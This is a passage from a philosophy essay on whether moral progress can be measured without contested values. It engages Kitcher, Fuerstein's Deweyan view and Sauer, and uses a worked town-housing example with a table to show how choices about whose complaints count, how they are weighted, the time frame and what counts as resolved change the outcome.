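Kitcher can use his test of warrant to answer Fuerstein's worry about oppressors, because an oppressor's complaint would have to hold up in an ideal conversation with the people he oppresses.

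This goes further than holism because it can exclude some demands without a prior list of acceptable values. It still isn't neutral, because the requirement to include everyone already contains much of the equality that a slaveholder rejects. He might refuse to discuss slavery with the people he enslaves, on the grounds that their opinions don't matter, and Kitcher can't use the conversation to refute him if he won't take part in it.

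Kitcher may not see this as a special weakness of ethics. He describes *Progressive Valuation*, a draft chapter, as part of a book on progress and method in several kinds of inquiry, including natural science, mathematics and religion. Scientists also need standards for good evidence before they can investigate, and nobody thinks this makes their results worthless. The comparison helps only up to a point, because people who reject engineering standards tend to build bridges that collapse, while a slaveholder who rejected equality could live comfortably for the rest of his life.

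Fuerstein's solution is to admit the values openly. His version of Dewey's theory assumes that everyone's considered judgment about their own life matters equally, and it relies on democracy and science to find arrangements that satisfy people on reflection. The Deweyan accepts that white nationalists who feel threatened by immigrants have a frustration, but predicts that their proposals could not survive an informed and sympathetic discussion with the people they want to keep out.

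Researchers could test part of this prediction. The citizens' assembly that used the Habermas Machine became more willing to admit asylum seekers, as a Deweyan would expect, although nearly half of its members still did not support the change. The assembly was also a weak test because it probably included very few asylum seekers.

Fuerstein acknowledges a drawback of the open approach. A theory strong enough to support the claim that American women made progress in the twentieth century is also strong enough to support ranking Sweden above Pakistan. He notes that only one of the ten best-ranked countries on the United Nations' index of gender inequality, and four of the best twenty, are outside the West as usually understood. He finds such rankings uncomfortable because Europeans so often used talk of progress to justify conquest, and he wonders whether the idea of progress is inherently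 liberal.

Sauer is less worried. He argues that one can judge that a society treats women badly without concluding that anyone should invade it. He also denies that moral disagreements usually divide whole cultures. Enslaved people in the American South 200 years ago, and many others, did not think slavery was fine, although people sometimes say that "they" did, unlike white and Black Americans today. By the same reasoning, someone who criticises the treatment of women in a country may well be agreeing with many of the women there.

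The Deweyan reply is the best of these, mainly because it lets people see what they are disagreeing about. If an AI system gives a country a low score for barring girls from school, an official who objects can learn that the score assumes equality between boys and girls, and can argue against that assumption. But anyone who accepts this reply has to give up the hope of measuring moral progress without defending disputed values.

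### A town with 700 complaints

A small example helps show where the values enter. Suppose 100 people move to a town of 5,000 to work in a new warehouse. Local landlords refuse to rent to them, so the newcomers sleep in cars and caravans, and all 100 complain to the council. Of the 600 established residents who also complain, 480 object to having the newcomers in the town at all. The other 120 say the wait for a doctor's appointment has grown from one week to three, and 15 of them have gone without treatment they needed.

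The council considers two policies. Under exclusion, it lets the landlords keep refusing and orders the caravans to move. A year later, 90 newcomers have left, of whom 50 have found homes elsewhere and 40 haven't. The remaining ten still sleep in their cars. The wait for a doctor is back to one week, everyone who needed treatment has had it, and all 600 residents are satisfied.

Under open housing, the council forbids landlords to turn people away for being newcomers. A year later, all 100 newcomers have homes. The 600 residents are still complaining, and 15 of them still lack treatment.

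An AI system could compare the policies in at least six ways. It could count all complaints, only the warranted ones, or unmet needs, and in each case it could include or leave out the newcomers who left. The table treats the complaints of people who left as unsettled, because they complained of being shut out of housing in this town and that never changed.

| Measure after one year | Exclusion | Open housing | Better score |
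|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints settled, counting people who left | 600 of 700 (86%) | 100 of 700 (14%) | Exclusion |
| All complaints settled, dropping people who left | 600 of 610 (98%) | 100 of 700 (14%) | Exclusion |
| Warranted complaints settled, counting people who left | 120 of 220 (55%) | 100 of 220 (45%) | Exclusion |
| Warranted complaints settled, dropping people who left | 120 of 130 (92%) | 100 of 220 (45%) | Exclusion |
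| People with unmet needs, counting people who left | 50 | 15 | Open housing |
| People with unmet needs, dropping people who left | 10 | 15 | Exclusion |

Exclusion scores better in five of the six rows, even though it leaves 50 people without a home. Most people would probably think this result is wrong, and anyone who does has to find the choices that produced it.

One choice is **whose problems count**. If the council excludes the 90 people who left, it can improve its score by driving away people who have problems. Excluding them might look like ordinary bookkeeping, since cities normally keep statistics on the people who live in them. On the measure of unmet needs, whether to count them alone determines which policy scores better.

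Whose problems count also depends on which complaints are warranted. The table assumes that the 480 residents who object to the newcomers' presence have no warranted complaint, because a fair discussion would include the newcomers, who could not reasonably accept that objection. This gives newcomers the same standing as people born in the town. Many people would deny that a country owes foreigners the same standing in decisions about immigration. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that countries may control who enters them, partly because this allows neighbourhoods inside them to stay open. If the newcomers came from another country, some people who would otherwise side with them might think that at least some of the 480 had a warranted complaint.

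Deciding how severe each problem is requires a second value judgment. The table counts every warranted complaint equally, so 120 complaints about a longer wait outweigh 100 from people sleeping in cars. Open housing would come out ahead if a newcomer's complaint counted for more than 1.2 times as much as a resident's, and almost everyone would give it that much extra weight. But when all 700 complaints are included, a newcomer's complaint would have to count for more than six times as much to change the result, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

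Unmet needs are no easier to add up. If one of the 15 residents without treatment has cancer, her need may be more urgent than that of a healthy man who sleeps in his car in June, but counting people gives both needs the same weight.

**The period** also matters. Residents who dislike newcomers in the first year may feel differently once they have worked together and their children have shared a classroom. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies in 2006 and found that contact between groups typically reduces prejudice, though many of the studies were not experiments. If only 100 of the 480 still objected after ten years, and a second doctor had opened a practice in the town, open housing would have settled 600 of the original 700 complaints, as many as exclusion settled in the first year.

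The result also depends on the starting date. If the analyst starts a month before the newcomers arrived, the town has no complaints at that point about housing or the wait for a doctor, so excluding the newcomers looks like a return to normal. They may have been just as badly housed where they came from, but that would be in another town's records.

Finally, somebody has to decide **what counts as resolved**. The council might listen to the 480 residents, explain why it will not keep people out of the town, and close their complaints. Courts treat a dismissed case as finished, and by that standard open housing would resolve 580 of the 700 complaints, or 83%. That standard is reasonable if the hearing was fair. But an official who can resolve complaints by rejecting them could also reject the newcomers' complaints and report every complaint as resolved.

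Roth would deny that exclusion resolved the problem, because it gave no weight to the newcomers' need for somewhere to live. She could also reasonably ask why the council considered only two policies. Open housing combined with a second doctor would have settled all 220 warranted complaints in the first year. That option is missing from the table because nobody proposed it, and no method of scoring the other two would have revealed it.

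### Unavoidable values need not be arbitrary

Every row in the table depends on a value judgment, and the objections to Kitcher and Jaeggi strongly support this claim. They provide very little support for the further claim that these judgments are arbitrary, so that the council might as well choose a row at random.

O'Connor and colleagues accept the first and reject the second. They think that nothing in the history or nature of morality gives their values special authority, but they still defend those values with ordinary reasons, such as what a policy does to the people who live under it. They write that realising these are merely our values is compatible with remembering that they are *our* values. They admit that such reasons may not persuade somebody whose basic values are radically different, but an argument can be good without persuading everyone.

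Some ways of counting are also bad for reasons that people on both sides can recognise. If the count drops the newcomers who left, a council could get a perfect score by expelling every resident who had a problem. The 480 residents would hardly want their own council to follow that rule if they fell ill or lost their jobs. Their objections may also rest on false beliefs. If many of them think the newcomers have caused a wave of burglaries, but the police have recorded no more burglaries than before, that part of their case fails.

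Sauer suggests another test, which he compares to John Stuart Mill's idea of asking people who have experienced two things which one they prefer. He says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. If moral change were only fashion, we would expect societies to move in both directions about equally often.

France, however, abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon's government restored it in 1802. It lasted in the French colonies until 1848. But the people who restored it had not been enslaved themselves, and many of those who had been fought to stay free. In Saint-Domingue they won, and founded Haiti in 1804. The test gives a very clear answer if the people asked have been both enslaved and free, but whoever runs it has to decide to ask them and not the planters.

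A value judgment is also less worrying when most of the alternatives would give the same result. Open housing settles more of the warranted complaints on any weighting that treats sleeping in a car as at least one and a quarter times as bad as waiting two more weeks for a doctor. People who disagree strongly about justice could accept that minimum. An AI system could try thousands of weightings and report which ones reverse the result, so that the council could see which of its disagreements affect it.

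Some disagreements would remain after all this. Suppose open housing left the newcomers safe and warm but permanently changed a village whose residents had spoken their own language for centuries. Better information and a demand for consistency might not settle how much weight the residents' loss deserves. The council would have to decide, and the most it could do for the losing side would be to hear them before deciding and tell them honestly what it had given up.

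The choice about the people who left is much easier, but the council is more likely to make it without noticing. Forty of them are still sleeping in their cars, perhaps two counties away. Unless someone decides to keep them in the count, they will drop out of it when a clerk deletes their old addresses.
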